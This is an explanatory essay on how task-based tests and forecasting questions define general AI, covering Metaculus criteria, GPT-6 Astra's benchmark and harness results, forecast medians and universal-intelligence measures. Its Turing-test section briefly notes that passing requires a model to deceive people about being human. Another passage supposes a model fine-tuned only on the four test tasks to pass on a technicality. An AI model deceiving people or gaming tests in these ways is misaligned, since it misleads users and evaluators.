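# Task-based tests of general AI and how well they predict transformative AI

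## What task-based criteria are and what they are meant to detect

A task-based criterion is a rule that counts an artificial intelligence (AI) system as general, or as advanced in some other stated sense, if it completes specified tasks to a specified standard. Proposed tasks include passing for human in a long conversation, assembling a model car and finishing a month of office work. Forecasters use these rules to settle questions about when general AI will arrive, researchers use them to measure progress, and companies cite them when announcing new systems.

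It is less clear how much can be inferred from a pass. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's language model, and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). (A language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to predict the next word, then trained further to follow instructions.) That same month, a Stockholm café with an AI manager was still failing to make a profit and had fewer than ten purchases on most days, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026).

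The comparison is loose. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026) reports that the café opened with Google's Gemini in charge, not Claude, and that human baristas made the coffee. Plenty of cafés with human managers fail too. Still, we can't safely assume that an AI system that could help prove the Riemann hypothesis would learn how much milk to order, as most people would expect of a person. So what can we learn about a system, and about the economy it is entering, from the tests it has passed?

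### The four parts of a criterion

A task-based criterion specifies a task, a pass mark, test conditions and a judge. A system that passes may fail if any one of these changes. Without them, two people could watch the same system at work and disagree about whether it is "an AI that can do an accountant's job". In this example, the task might be to close one month's books for a firm of fifty people, and the pass mark might be no more errors than the firm's own accountant usually makes. The conditions might allow five working days and the firm's usual software, but forbid human help and training the system on that firm's past accounts. The judge might be an outside auditor who does not know whether a person or a machine did the work.

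The results that OpenAI published for its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026 show that whether a system passes a task-based test can depend on the task chosen. Most were scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored the same way each time so that researchers can compare systems. Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics, and 100% on ExploitBench, which measures skill at turning software flaws into working attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. It scored much lower on two benchmarks closer to office work: 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which covers workflows of several steps, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. These percentages are not directly comparable because benchmarks differ in difficulty, and 41% on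 a hard one may be a greater achievement than 98% on an easier one. Even so, a forecaster with a pass mark of 90% would have declared success in September if they had chosen FrontierMath, but not if they had chosen AutomationBench.

Pass marks are usually based on human performance, so it matters which people are used. Matching a typical accountant is much easier than matching the best one in the country. It also matters whether the mark applies to the average score or to every task. A system that completes each of 20 independent tasks with probability 0.9 will average 90%, but its chance of completing all 20 is only about 12% (0.9 to the power of 20). Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between the best systems once those systems score close to the maximum, which researchers call saturation. ExploitBench, for example, cannot measure any improvement over Astra.

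Test conditions can change a score just as much. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the organisation ARC Prize, places an AI agent in an unfamiliar, game-like environment. (An agent is a model that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using software or other tools, instead of giving one answer.) The agent gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the aim. Human testers solve practically all of the environments. The same model, Astra, scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a custom one. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. The standard harness removes the model's reasoning after every move, so that models from different companies face equal conditions. The custom harness let Astra keep that reasoning, much as a person would remember what they had just tried. Both choices are defensible,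 so a bet that specified only "90% on ARC-AGI-3" would be hard to settle.

The conditions of a test also include what the system has already seen in training. If the test questions or close copies of them appear in a model's training text, nobody can tell whether it worked out the answers or recalled them. Researchers call this contamination. The usual defences are to keep the questions secret or to write new ones after the model's training has ended, but secret questions can leak and new ones often resemble old ones.

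A task-based test also needs a way to judge the result, and mathematics has the best. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that within a day of Alpöge's release, volunteers had run the proof through several independent checking programs and confirmed that it proved the Riemann hypothesis rather than a similar statement. Nobody had to trust the prover or even follow the argument. Few other tasks can be checked this reliably. People have to judge a conversation or a consultant's report, and they disagree with one another and are swayed by fluent prose. A café's profit looks more objective, but it depends on the location, the competition and the coffee as well as the manager's skill.

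### General ability, replacement and transformation

Most task-based criteria are meant to show whether an AI system has general ability, whether it could replace knowledge workers (people paid mainly to think, communicate and use a computer), or whether it will transform society. In public debate about AI, people often switch between these three questions within a single sentence.

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), here means a system that can do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can do. Wikipedia's definition in 2016 required success at "any intellectual task that a human being can" perform, so one persistent failure would disqualify a system. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "generally smarter than humans", which allows a few failures but requires a higher level of performance. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*,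 points out that generality and level of performance are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that on the generality dimension AGI arrived when machines began to have language. Joscha Bach, another researcher Musser interviewed, thinks that today's systems still do not qualify, because a truly intelligent one would not need to read the entire internet first. His objection is about how much material a system needs to learn from, which can differ enormously between two systems with identical scores.

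The best-known definition of AGI is closer to the second target. OpenAI's Charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard splits this into breadth, across many kinds of work, and autonomy, meaning that no human has to direct each step. Read literally, the definition covers more than knowledge work, since nursing and bricklaying are economically valuable. It doesn't mention price, so a system that outperformed every lawyer but charged a hundred times a lawyer's fee could still count, even though it would replace no lawyers. It also doesn't specify a date for judging which work is economically valuable, so the standard changes over time. When machines start to do a task cheaply, the price of that task falls, and it makes up a smaller share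 of the work that counts as valuable.

The same observation can count for one target and against another. Ben Goertzel, who helped to establish the term AGI, told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do on his own. Goertzel meant this as a criticism, because he finds that it lacks a creative spark, but an employer who wants to cut payroll might see it as a reason to use Astra.

Transformative AI is a different sort of idea. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the term on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was deciding how much to spend on the risks of AI. Roughly, AI is transformative if it brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Because that leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed version, which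 a technology can satisfy in any of three ways:

- AI systems could carry out, without human help, all the necessary functions of human scientists in developing some other technology that becomes widely credited as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of the world's wages.
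- A technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself become the main driver of such a transition.

The second route fills two of the gaps in OpenAI's wording by specifying a price and fixing the list of work at a date. It is also hard to meet for a system that only works at a computer. Much of the world's full-time work in 2016 was manual, so replacing every knowledge worker might not reach half of all jobs. It would come closer to half of all wages, since desk jobs tend to pay better.

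Another version of the definition replaces the historical comparison with a growth rate. AI counts as transformative if it raises the growth of world output about tenfold, from the 2 or 3% a year of recent decades to 20 or 30%. An economy doubles in about 23 years at 3% growth and in under three at 30%. Using a number helps prevent misreadings. Open Philanthropy found that most people misunderstood its definition, perhaps partly because it sounded like the widespread talk of a "4th industrial revolution". The internet would not qualify on the growth measure, because the world economy kept growing at a few per cent a year while the internet spread.

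AGI refers to what a system can do, and transformative AI to what happens to the world because of it. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* draws much the same contrast. Testers can examine an ability in a laboratory before anyone has bought the product, but the system's effect depends on whether firms adopt it, whether regulators allow it and what it costs to run. A fully general system that never left its developer's building would not be transformative. Conversely, Karnofsky imagined systems that read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments so well that technology advances at the pace of the industrial revolution, but that lack many abilities any adult has. Such systems would be transformative and would fail most tests of general AI.

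Karnofsky's definitions fall on both sides of this distinction. The rough one concerns an effect, but the jobs-and-wages route in the detailed one concerns a capability, what systems *could* do at a given cost. Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other and thought only that a technology meeting the detailed one would "quite likely" meet the rough one. That is a prediction about economies, and much of the disagreement over what can be predicted from passed tests is about whether it is correct.

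### Why forecasters settle for tasks

Forecasting questions ask about tasks such as model cars and exams, even if the effects of AI are what matter, because a forecast can be scored only once everyone agrees on what happened. Under the Brier rule, a common scoring method, a forecaster who gave an event a 70% chance receives a penalty of (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. The outcome must therefore be recorded as either one or zero, so forecasting platforms such as Metaculus attach resolution criteria to each question, which are written rules for deciding the outcome.

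None of the definitions of AGI above can do that job alone, because none specifies who decides whether a system meets it. The launch of Astra illustrates the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, believed that the model qualified and told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Business Standard noted that OpenAI's launch materials made no such formal claim, and only days earlier the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term". Musser concluded that AGI had arrived several years before by some older definitions, while by others the systems still lacked essential faculties. Two people who bet in 2020 on whether OpenAI would reach AGI by the end of 2026 could now both claim to have won.

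Forecasters use tasks as a measurable proxy for AI's economic effects because a task can give a result on the day it is attempted. Economic effects are observable too, and a growth threshold would make a good forecasting question, but it would resolve late. Statistical agencies publish their figures months after the fact and then revise them, and economists argue about causes for years. A question that resolves only after the economy has changed also gives no warning.

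The ideal proxy would be a task that no system could manage without general ability. Agüera y Arcas suggests that language is such a task and calls it "AGI-complete", because a model has to learn a good deal about the world to predict text well, and once it has mastered language, it can be asked to do an open-ended range of things. But the link does not hold in people, who can lose their language to brain damage and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. A task may therefore be evidence of wider ability in one kind of system but not in another. ARC Prize also declined to treat Astra's 99.9% as proof of AGI, saying that its game environments are closed and rule-bound in a way that the world is not.

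The proxies in use fall into four groups. In imitation tests, judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. Exams and games set problems that have a right answer or a clear way to win. Robotics tests require a system to handle physical objects, for instance by building a model from a kit. In tests of long or paid work, the system does a project that would take a skilled person hours, days or weeks, or a job that a client once paid for. Evaluators then compare the result with what a competent professional would deliver.

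## How forecasting platforms define general AI

Many of the dates people quote for the arrival of general AI come from two questions on Metaculus, a forecasting platform where volunteers earn points for accuracy. Forecasters often call them the weak question, about the first "weakly general" AI system, and the strong question, about the first "general" one. Each requires a single system to pass four tests. Metaculus counts about 1,800 forecasters on the weak question and 1,900 on the strong one.

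### The weak question

The weak question is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). Its author, Anthony Aguirre, is a physicist and a co-founder of Metaculus. An early version of the text, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, lists four things the system must do:

- It reliably passes a Turing test (the best-known imitation test) of the kind that would win a silver medal in the Loebner Prize.
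- It scores at least 90% on Winogrande, or on a similar set of questions where people score 90% or more. Each question turns on an ambiguous word, as in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader has to work out that "it" means the trophy.
- It reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of an SAT paper (the American college entrance exam) from about 2015 to 2020, working from images of the pages. In 2016 that took a score of 600 out of 800.
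- It learns Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from 1984, using only the picture on the screen and the standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The early text describes all of this as easy for a typical college-educated person. That overstates how easy it is, since about three in four SAT takers fall short of the mathematics mark.

The Turing test clause refers to a contest that no longer takes place. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* reconstructs the format of the 2018 final from archived web pages. The final had four judges, four programs, four people and four rounds. In each round a judge questioned one program and one person for 25 minutes, and a program had to fool half the judges to win silver. The organisers ran the contest once more in 2019, without judges, and then ended it. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner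 Prize award a silver medal* (2021), resolved as "Ambiguous". Another, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, had closed to forecasts by 2024 but had not yet been resolved.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize* argues that this is the hardest of the four clauses because it is the only one with an opponent, a judge who can keep probing any weak point they find. The clause is also vague about what "reliably" means. If a program imitated people so well that every judge could only guess, it would fool at least two of four judges, and so win the silver medal, only about 69% of the time.

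Two of the clauses originally limited how much data a system could learn from. One set the limit of 100 hours of play, or about 22 million frames at 60 frames a second. Earlier game-playing programs often trained on many times that. The other allowed fewer than ten SAT papers in the training data, though it did not restrict other mathematics problems. These limits address the sort of objection Joscha Bach made about how much today's systems have to read. But language models train on much of the web, which contains far more than ten SAT papers, so a strict reading of the SAT limit would have ruled out nearly every leading model. Few developers publish enough about their data for anyone to check whether a model met it.

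Metaculus seems to have dropped the SAT limit, probably after July 2023, when The Decoder still described the exam clause as one to be met without explicit training. The change makes the question easier to resolve, but a system that has seen hundreds of SAT papers can show only that it does SAT mathematics well, not that it learned to do so from a little material, as a student does.

The question's title has also changed. It once referred to the first "Artificial General Intelligence system" and now refers to a "weakly general" one. The new title fits the criteria better, since even the early text described the bar as "arguably somewhat lower" than that of another Metaculus question, on parity between humans and machines. Even so, people often quote this question's median as a date for AGI, a reading the old title encouraged.

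### The strong question

An older version of the strong question survives in full on Manifold, a site where users bet play money on questions that they mostly write themselves. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus criteria and promises to resolve the same way. The system has to do the following:

- It passes a two-hour Turing test in which people can send images and audio as well as text, and in which the judges ask difficult questions chosen to favour the humans and expose the machine.
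- It assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. Whoever runs the test may supply suitable robot hardware.
- It averages at least 90% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from law to physics, and scores at least 75% in every subject.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises. Only one attempt at each problem counts, and the program has to pass every test case.

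These tasks only have to be possible for "at least some humans", which allows for much rarer skills than the weak question does. Few people could score 90% across 57 subjects. But one demonstration is enough for both the Turing test and the car, even though the system is supposed to pass the Turing test "reliably" and to have general robotic abilities. A robot that built the car properly once in ten attempts would satisfy the clause if its owners filmed the successful attempt.

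The MMLU clause has since become easier to meet. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, which preserves a copy of the page from 26 February 2026, shows only the 90% average, without the rule about every subject. A system that scored 91% in 56 subjects and 60% in the remaining one would average about 90.5%, so it would pass now but would have failed before. The old rule penalised the kind of unevenness that makes people doubt whether a system is general. Manifold's copy still includes that rule, so traders there could end up arguing over a system that had already settled the question on Metaculus.

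### What counts as one system

Both questions require "a single unified software system". The system must be integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question, or report its progress while it plays the game or builds the car. This requirement is meant to exclude bundles of specialised programs. A developer could put a chatbot, an exam solver and an Atari player behind one interface, with a few lines of code to send each task to the right program. Such a bundle might pass every test without being any more general than the programs in it.

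Asking a system to talk about its play was a good filter in 2020, when programs that were good at Atari games could not hold a conversation, but it is a poor one now. A developer could fine-tune a single language model (train it further on a narrow set of examples) on chat transcripts, Winograd-style sentences, SAT papers and Montezuma's Revenge. The model would then do all four tasks and chat about its moves. It might be no better than the original model at anything else, and perhaps worse, because fine-tuning on one task can damage performance on others. Its explanations would not have to be true either, since according to both questions the clause isn't really meant as a test of introspection.

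The list of four tasks cannot establish generality on its own, because Metaculus published the tasks years ago and the clause does not forbid training a system for them. The usual reply is that the tasks are so different that any one system able to do them all would have to be general, which would be convincing if the developer did not know the tasks in advance. The text also calls for a system "applicable to many problems", which might give a judge grounds to reject a model that could do only the four tasks, so a good deal depends on that judge.

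A more practical difficulty is deciding what counts as part of the system. The best models now work inside a harness, and a better harness can raise a mediocre score to a nearly perfect one, as with GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores. A harness that only stores the model's notes seems compatible with a unified system. The clause does not settle whether the same is true of a harness that turns each frame of a game into a list of coordinates, or one that calls a separate vision model to do so. This question will matter more often than that of the deliberately fine-tuned model, which nobody seems to have built.

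### Who decides

No organisation has to hold any of these tests. In its early wording, the weak question can resolve on a direct demonstration or on a confident, credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it. In the strong question, the same kind of three-person committee can also decide that a system qualifies when nobody has demonstrated or claimed that it does. Metaculus administrators judge whether a Turing test was well designed.

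Because the author picks both experts, he could in principle decide the verdict by choosing people who agree with him. Metaculus relies on his good faith, and there is no particular reason to doubt it. But a forecaster who expects a close case has to predict what the author and both experts will think, as well as what a machine can do.

A developer's statement has to address the listed criteria, so Greg Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" would not be enough. According to Fried, Brockman gave a personal view and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Developers have little reason to be more precise, because passing for human over several hours of hostile questioning requires a system to lie well about being a person, and most companies don't want to advertise that skill. On Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market about a similarly demanding Turing test, one trader doubted that anyone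 had planned such a test, and another thought that no company would train a model to deceive people to the extent required.

The rules use the date when someone first publicly described the winning system and its capabilities, not the date of the judges' verdict. If Astra passed all four tests in 2028, the weak question might therefore resolve to September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra. A forecaster who believes that a current model could already pass, and that someone will eventually run the tests, should give a past date.

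### Astra and Montezuma's Revenge

In September 2026 the investor Joey Krug released a video of Astra playing Montezuma's Revenge. The run included pauses while the model reasoned, and it stopped at level 3. It mattered because other parts of the weak question already looked easy. In February the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick had written that leading models had met several of its benchmarks, according to Blockchain News. (Several models passing one test each would not be enough, of course, because the question requires one system to pass them all.)

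The clause requires the player to explore 24 rooms, not to finish the game, so Astra could still meet it despite stopping at level 3. Each level has 24 rooms, but a player can complete a level without entering all of them, so reaching level 3 doesn't prove that Astra explored all 24. Proving that would require a log of the rooms it visited.

The pauses are probably acceptable. The clause allows the "equivalent" of 100 hours of real-time play, which suggests counting time within the game and ignoring the time the computer takes between frames. It also seems to be aimed at learning and exploration. Pausing does change the test, because a person at the original Atari console had no pause button and had to time each jump as the enemies moved, whereas a model that can stop the game can rely on planning instead of reflexes. If the pauses did count towards the 100 hours, their total length would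 have to be recorded.

It is harder to tell whether Astra *learned* the game. Fans have published maps and walkthroughs of Montezuma's Revenge for decades, and a model trained on the web has probably read some of them. A player who already knows where the keys are is not exploring in quite the sense the author must have meant. The clause limits hours of play but not reading, so judges could reasonably disagree.

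The inputs are also in doubt. The rules allow the system to use only what is on the screen, but a screen recording does not show what the harness sent to the model. It could have sent only pictures, or it could have added the player's position from the emulator's memory. Other amateur demonstrations raise the same problem. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model beats Valve's Portal game solo in 24 hours* describes how an enthusiast going by CozyBlaze had Astra finish a three-dimensional puzzle game without a walkthrough. Such videos are good evidence that the model can play, but resolving the question would also require the code and logs.

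The "unified" clause seems the easiest to meet here, since Astra can presumably describe what it is doing as it plays. But even after a flawless, fully documented run, Astra would still have to pass the Turing test, and there is no sign that anyone has tested it in a Loebner-style final. Metaculus still listed both of its questions as unresolved in the latest available figures, which date from between July and October 2026 and may predate Krug's video.

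### What the forecasts have been

The community median, the usual summary of a Metaculus forecast, is the date by which forecasters as a group give the event a 50% chance of happening. The Decoder reported the weak question's median for July 2023 and for a year earlier. Metaculus listings give later medians for both questions. Longterm Wiki's copies, including one from 15 March 2026 in its *Metaculus AGI Question*, add two more for the strong question.

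| Date of forecast | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | October 2042 | – |
| End of October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | – |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 26 February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| About June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| July to October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

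The median date for weak AGI fell by about fourteen years in 2022 and then stopped getting much closer. It was two and a half years away in July 2023, two years away in October 2025 and still two years away in June 2026, even though language models improved enormously over that period. The question did not resolve by January 2026, the median date in July 2023, or by 18 October 2025, the median date when a Manifold user opened the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*.

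One explanation is that forecasters were waiting for an AI to pass the Turing test, or for somebody to hold the test. A separate Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), provides some evidence for this. It allows less than 30 minutes of learning, under a two-hundredth of what the weak question allows, yet in November 2025 its median was 29 April 2026, nearly eighteen months earlier than the weak question's. Only 62 people had forecast on it, so the comparison is rough, but they evidently did not expect the Atari game to delay the weak question's resolution.

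Forecasters are very uncertain about both dates. In the latest figures, the middle 50% of the probability runs from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 for the weak question, and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the strong question. This means forecasters saw about a one in four chance that the strong question would still be open in late 2036.

The two medians were about twelve years apart in October 2022, more than five and a half years apart in October 2025 and a little over three years apart in the latest figures. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the model car and the longer, harsher Turing test, since the best models already do well on exams like MMLU. The gap is therefore a poor estimate of how long a weakly general system will need to become fully general. A system that could do every desk job but could not assemble the model car would leave the strong question open.

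Metaculus forecasters also expect the first superintelligent AI to arrive about 28 months after the first weak AGI. Adding that to the median date for weak AGI gives January 2030, about ten months before the median date for a system that can build the car and pass the other tests. The comparison is rough, because medians don't add up exactly and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, against 1,800 for the weak AGI question. Some forecasters may expect superintelligence to come before good robot hands. It is also possible that many of them are responding to the questions' titles rather than the specified tests, and take "general AI" to mean something different each time.

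Nobody knows how many forecasters have read the criteria. Some clearly have, such as a trader on Manifold's "weak AGI" market who bet against it because of Montezuma's Revenge and the "unified" clause. The discussion around the strong question suggests that others are thinking more broadly. Metaculus lets users propose and vote on factors that could change the forecast, and the eight shown in Longterm Wiki's March copy include a war over Taiwan, US regulation, a funding collapse and the reliability of AI agents. None concerns Turing tests or model cars. This is weak evidence, because these factors could delay almost any AI milestone, but people who had the resolution criteria in mind might have mentioned robotics.

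If many forecasters answer based on a question's title rather than its criteria, the median can move for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose 51 forecasters have read the criteria and predict 2032, because they think it will take that long for someone to hold the Turing test. Another 49 go by the title and predict 2026, because they think Astra is already general AI. The median is 2032. If two people who saw only the title replace two who read the criteria, the median becomes 2026, although no one has changed their mind.

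The median date for strong general AI moved 27 months earlier between June and the latest figures. The shift may reflect real news about robots or a general impression that AI was speeding up, and readers can't tell which from the median alone. Medians from these questions are best read as rough measures of informed opinion about AI progress, and the exact dates depend on tests that may never take place.

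### Other ways to settle the question

Anthony's *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (2016) tests for parity with an exam, and Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030* reproduces the rules. Three expert interviewers spend two hours asking a machine and three graduate students from leading research universities the same questions. The students are one each from physics, mathematics and computer science. The interviewers choose questions that favour the students and may make up new ones as they go. Everyone can use the internet but cannot consult other people, and a neutral third party marks the answers without knowing whose they are. Manifold's version does not specify what margin counts as a pass.

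This design avoids some of the weak question's problems. Fresh questions make contamination less likely, and the machine does not have to pretend to be a person or hide how much it knows. In 2020 the weak question's author thought that his new test would be the easier of the two to pass. That may well have reversed since, because a system that can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis would probably do well in a mathematics exam, even if it were poor at casual conversation. By November 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave parity before 2040 a 96% chance. But the exam covers only three subjects, all with answers that are relatively easy to check, and two hours of it would reveal little about whether the machine could do practical work such as running a café.

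Manifold's version will also resolve even if nobody holds the test. If no suitable test has settled the question by the end of 2029, the market's creator will resolve it to their own estimate of the probability that an existing system could pass. A market that resolves at 80%, for instance, pays "yes" bettors 80% of the full amount. The creator has promised not to trade, but traders are still partly betting on the creator's opinion, which they have to guess years ahead.

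Other markets rely on judgement from the start. The "weak AGI" market for 2025 was to resolve on whether "industry experts" agreed that weak AGI had arrived, and one person refused to trade because they considered such experts biased. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* will resolve after the strong question does, based on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the system that met the criteria AGI. As a guide, the creator asks whether anything fundamental, rather than a shortage of computing power or other resources, stops the system from running a company, developing medicines or fighting a war. Only a handful of people had traded, and they put the chance that the Metaculus criteria are too weak at 76%.

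Unlike a fixed list, a judge can reject a model fine-tuned on four tasks and consider evidence that the question's author did not foresee. But relying on judgement brings back the disagreement over the meaning of AGI that the list of tasks was supposed to remove. The choice depends on whether one worries more about a system that passes on a technicality or a judge whose standards change.

A company's announcement is much easier to verify. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a market offered through a cryptocurrency wallet, resolves to "yes" if any company officially and explicitly announces that it has achieved AGI. Phrases such as "AGI-like" and "near-AGI" do not count. Traders put the chance at 64% before 2029 and 73% before 2031. Brockman came close to such an announcement at the launch of Astra. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* quotes him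 telling reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there." A company president's personal opinion probably does not count as an official announcement, although traders might dispute that.

Markets of this kind forecast what companies will say, and companies have reasons to claim or not claim AGI that have little to do with their systems. Until April 2026, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft said that certain payments would end once OpenAI was judged to have reached AGI. Under the amended agreement, the payments run through 2030 regardless of technical progress. The same announcement about the same model would therefore have different financial consequences before and after the amendment.

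Employees preparing an announcement are the people best placed to predict it. Solflare's rules bar anyone with important non-public information from trading, but the ban is hard to enforce. Companies have been rushing to stop staff from betting on confidential information, as Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI*, and wagers on a single OpenAI model release had reached nearly $10 million.

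## What a finite set of tasks can show about general ability

Anyone who treats the weak question's date as a date for AGI is inferring from four passed tasks that the system could also do thousands of untested ones. A longer list of tasks would make that inference stronger, but not certain. After the launch of GPT-6 Astra, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) compared the model against more than a dozen tests and frameworks that researchers have proposed, and noted that no test for AGI is generally accepted.

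Success on a finite set of tasks could show general ability for any of three reasons. The tasks may be a fair sample of all the tasks that matter. One task in the set may be so demanding that only a general system could do it. Or scores on different tasks may be correlated because they depend on a shared ability, so that a few scores are enough to predict the rest.

In every case, the passes must all come from the same system. Within days of Astra's launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the company, a more capable unreleased model had produced the proposed proof, and Astra had formalised and checked it. AGI Society points out that when a company demonstrates abilities across several systems, no single system necessarily has them all.

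### Tasks as a sample

Pollsters can learn about millions of voters from a thousand interviews because they choose the thousand more or less at random. The same arithmetic works for tasks. Suppose someone drew four tasks at random from a list of everything people do with their minds, and a system passed all four. A system that could do only 47% of the list would pass all four about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). So at the usual 95% confidence level, four passes would show only that the system can do at least 47% of the list. It would take 29 passes in a row to support a claim of 90%.

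Allowing some failures weakens the conclusion further. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. If the ten tasks were drawn at random, eight passes would show with 95% confidence only that the system could pass at least about 49% of the tasks in the pool they came from.

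However, researchers pick tasks that are easy to set and mark rather than drawing them at random, and these tend to be the tasks that AI companies can train for. Wiblin makes this point in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* about one of the most-watched charts of AI progress, which tracks the length of tasks that models can complete. Its tasks are mostly clearly specified jobs in software, security and machine learning, which is probably the work that AI does best. A computer can check whether a program runs, so developers can let a model attempt thousands of such problems and reinforce whatever worked. It is much harder to train a model to manage staff this way. There may also be a bias towards tasks that models do badly, since a benchmark attracts attention when it makes the best models look bad.

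A fair sample needs a population to draw from, but no list of all cognitive tasks exists, and it isn't clear how to count them. "Answering an email" could be one task or a million, and a system's success rate over "all tasks" depends on how they are counted. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) avoids this problem by defining the population mathematically. It condenses dozens of informal definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An environment here is anything that receives an agent's actions and sends back observations and a reward. In one of the paper's examples, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent guesses how many will land heads and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent eventually notices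 and changes its guess.

Their score for an agent π adds up its performance in every environment μ that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ, so simple environments count for more. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments.

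In principle, a finite test could reveal a lot about this score. The weights add up to at most 1, so testing an agent in environments with a combined weight of 0.9 would determine its score to within 0.1. But those would be the simplest environments, and *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) criticises the definition for giving them so much weight. A program that simulated a café, with its suppliers and customers, would be enormously long, so an agent's success at running the café would hardly affect its score. There is also no way to calculate K in general. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter describe finding a replacement for it as the key challenge in building a practical test, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) regards the measure as a theoretical definition that cannot be applied directly to real agents.

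The formula is still useful because it makes the choice of weights explicit. Someone who claims that a system can do "most" tasks has also chosen weights, usually without saying so. An employer might weight tasks by the wages people earn for them, and a system could do well on that measure and badly on Legg and Hutter's.

### Tasks that only a general system could do

Computer scientists call a problem AI-complete if solving it would require solving the whole problem of artificial intelligence. If there were such a task, passing it once would be enough to show general ability, without testing a sample of tasks.

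Skill at chess, which once seemed a good test of general intelligence, is evidence of it in people but not in machines. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 and could do nothing else. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) explains the difference. No one is born knowing how to play chess, so a strong human player must have used some general ability to learn it, and could have used that ability to learn many other things. Engineers can give a machine the skill by writing it in by hand or supplying practically unlimited practice, which Chollet describes as "buying" skill, and the general intelligence involved is then theirs rather than the machine's.

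Chollet concludes that skill at a single task never demonstrates intelligence, unless the task itself is to acquire skills across a broad range of other tasks. Observers once had good reasons to expect a chess champion to be intelligent, based on every champion they had met, but those reasons didn't apply to Deep Blue. Sceptics are often accused of moving the goalposts whenever a machine does something impressive, a complaint that Chollet thinks confuses the process of intelligence with its product.

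Language, Blaise Agüera y Arcas's candidate, has been a better sign of general ability than chess. Programs trained only to predict text turned out to be good at translation, summarising and much else that researchers had built separate programs for. But it is hard to name a specific language test that only a general system could pass. The closest are tests whose content an examiner can change at will, such as an open conversation that can turn to arithmetic, jokes or office politics. Even these tests only sample a system's abilities, because an examiner can cover only so many subjects in two hours and the result depends on which ones they choose.

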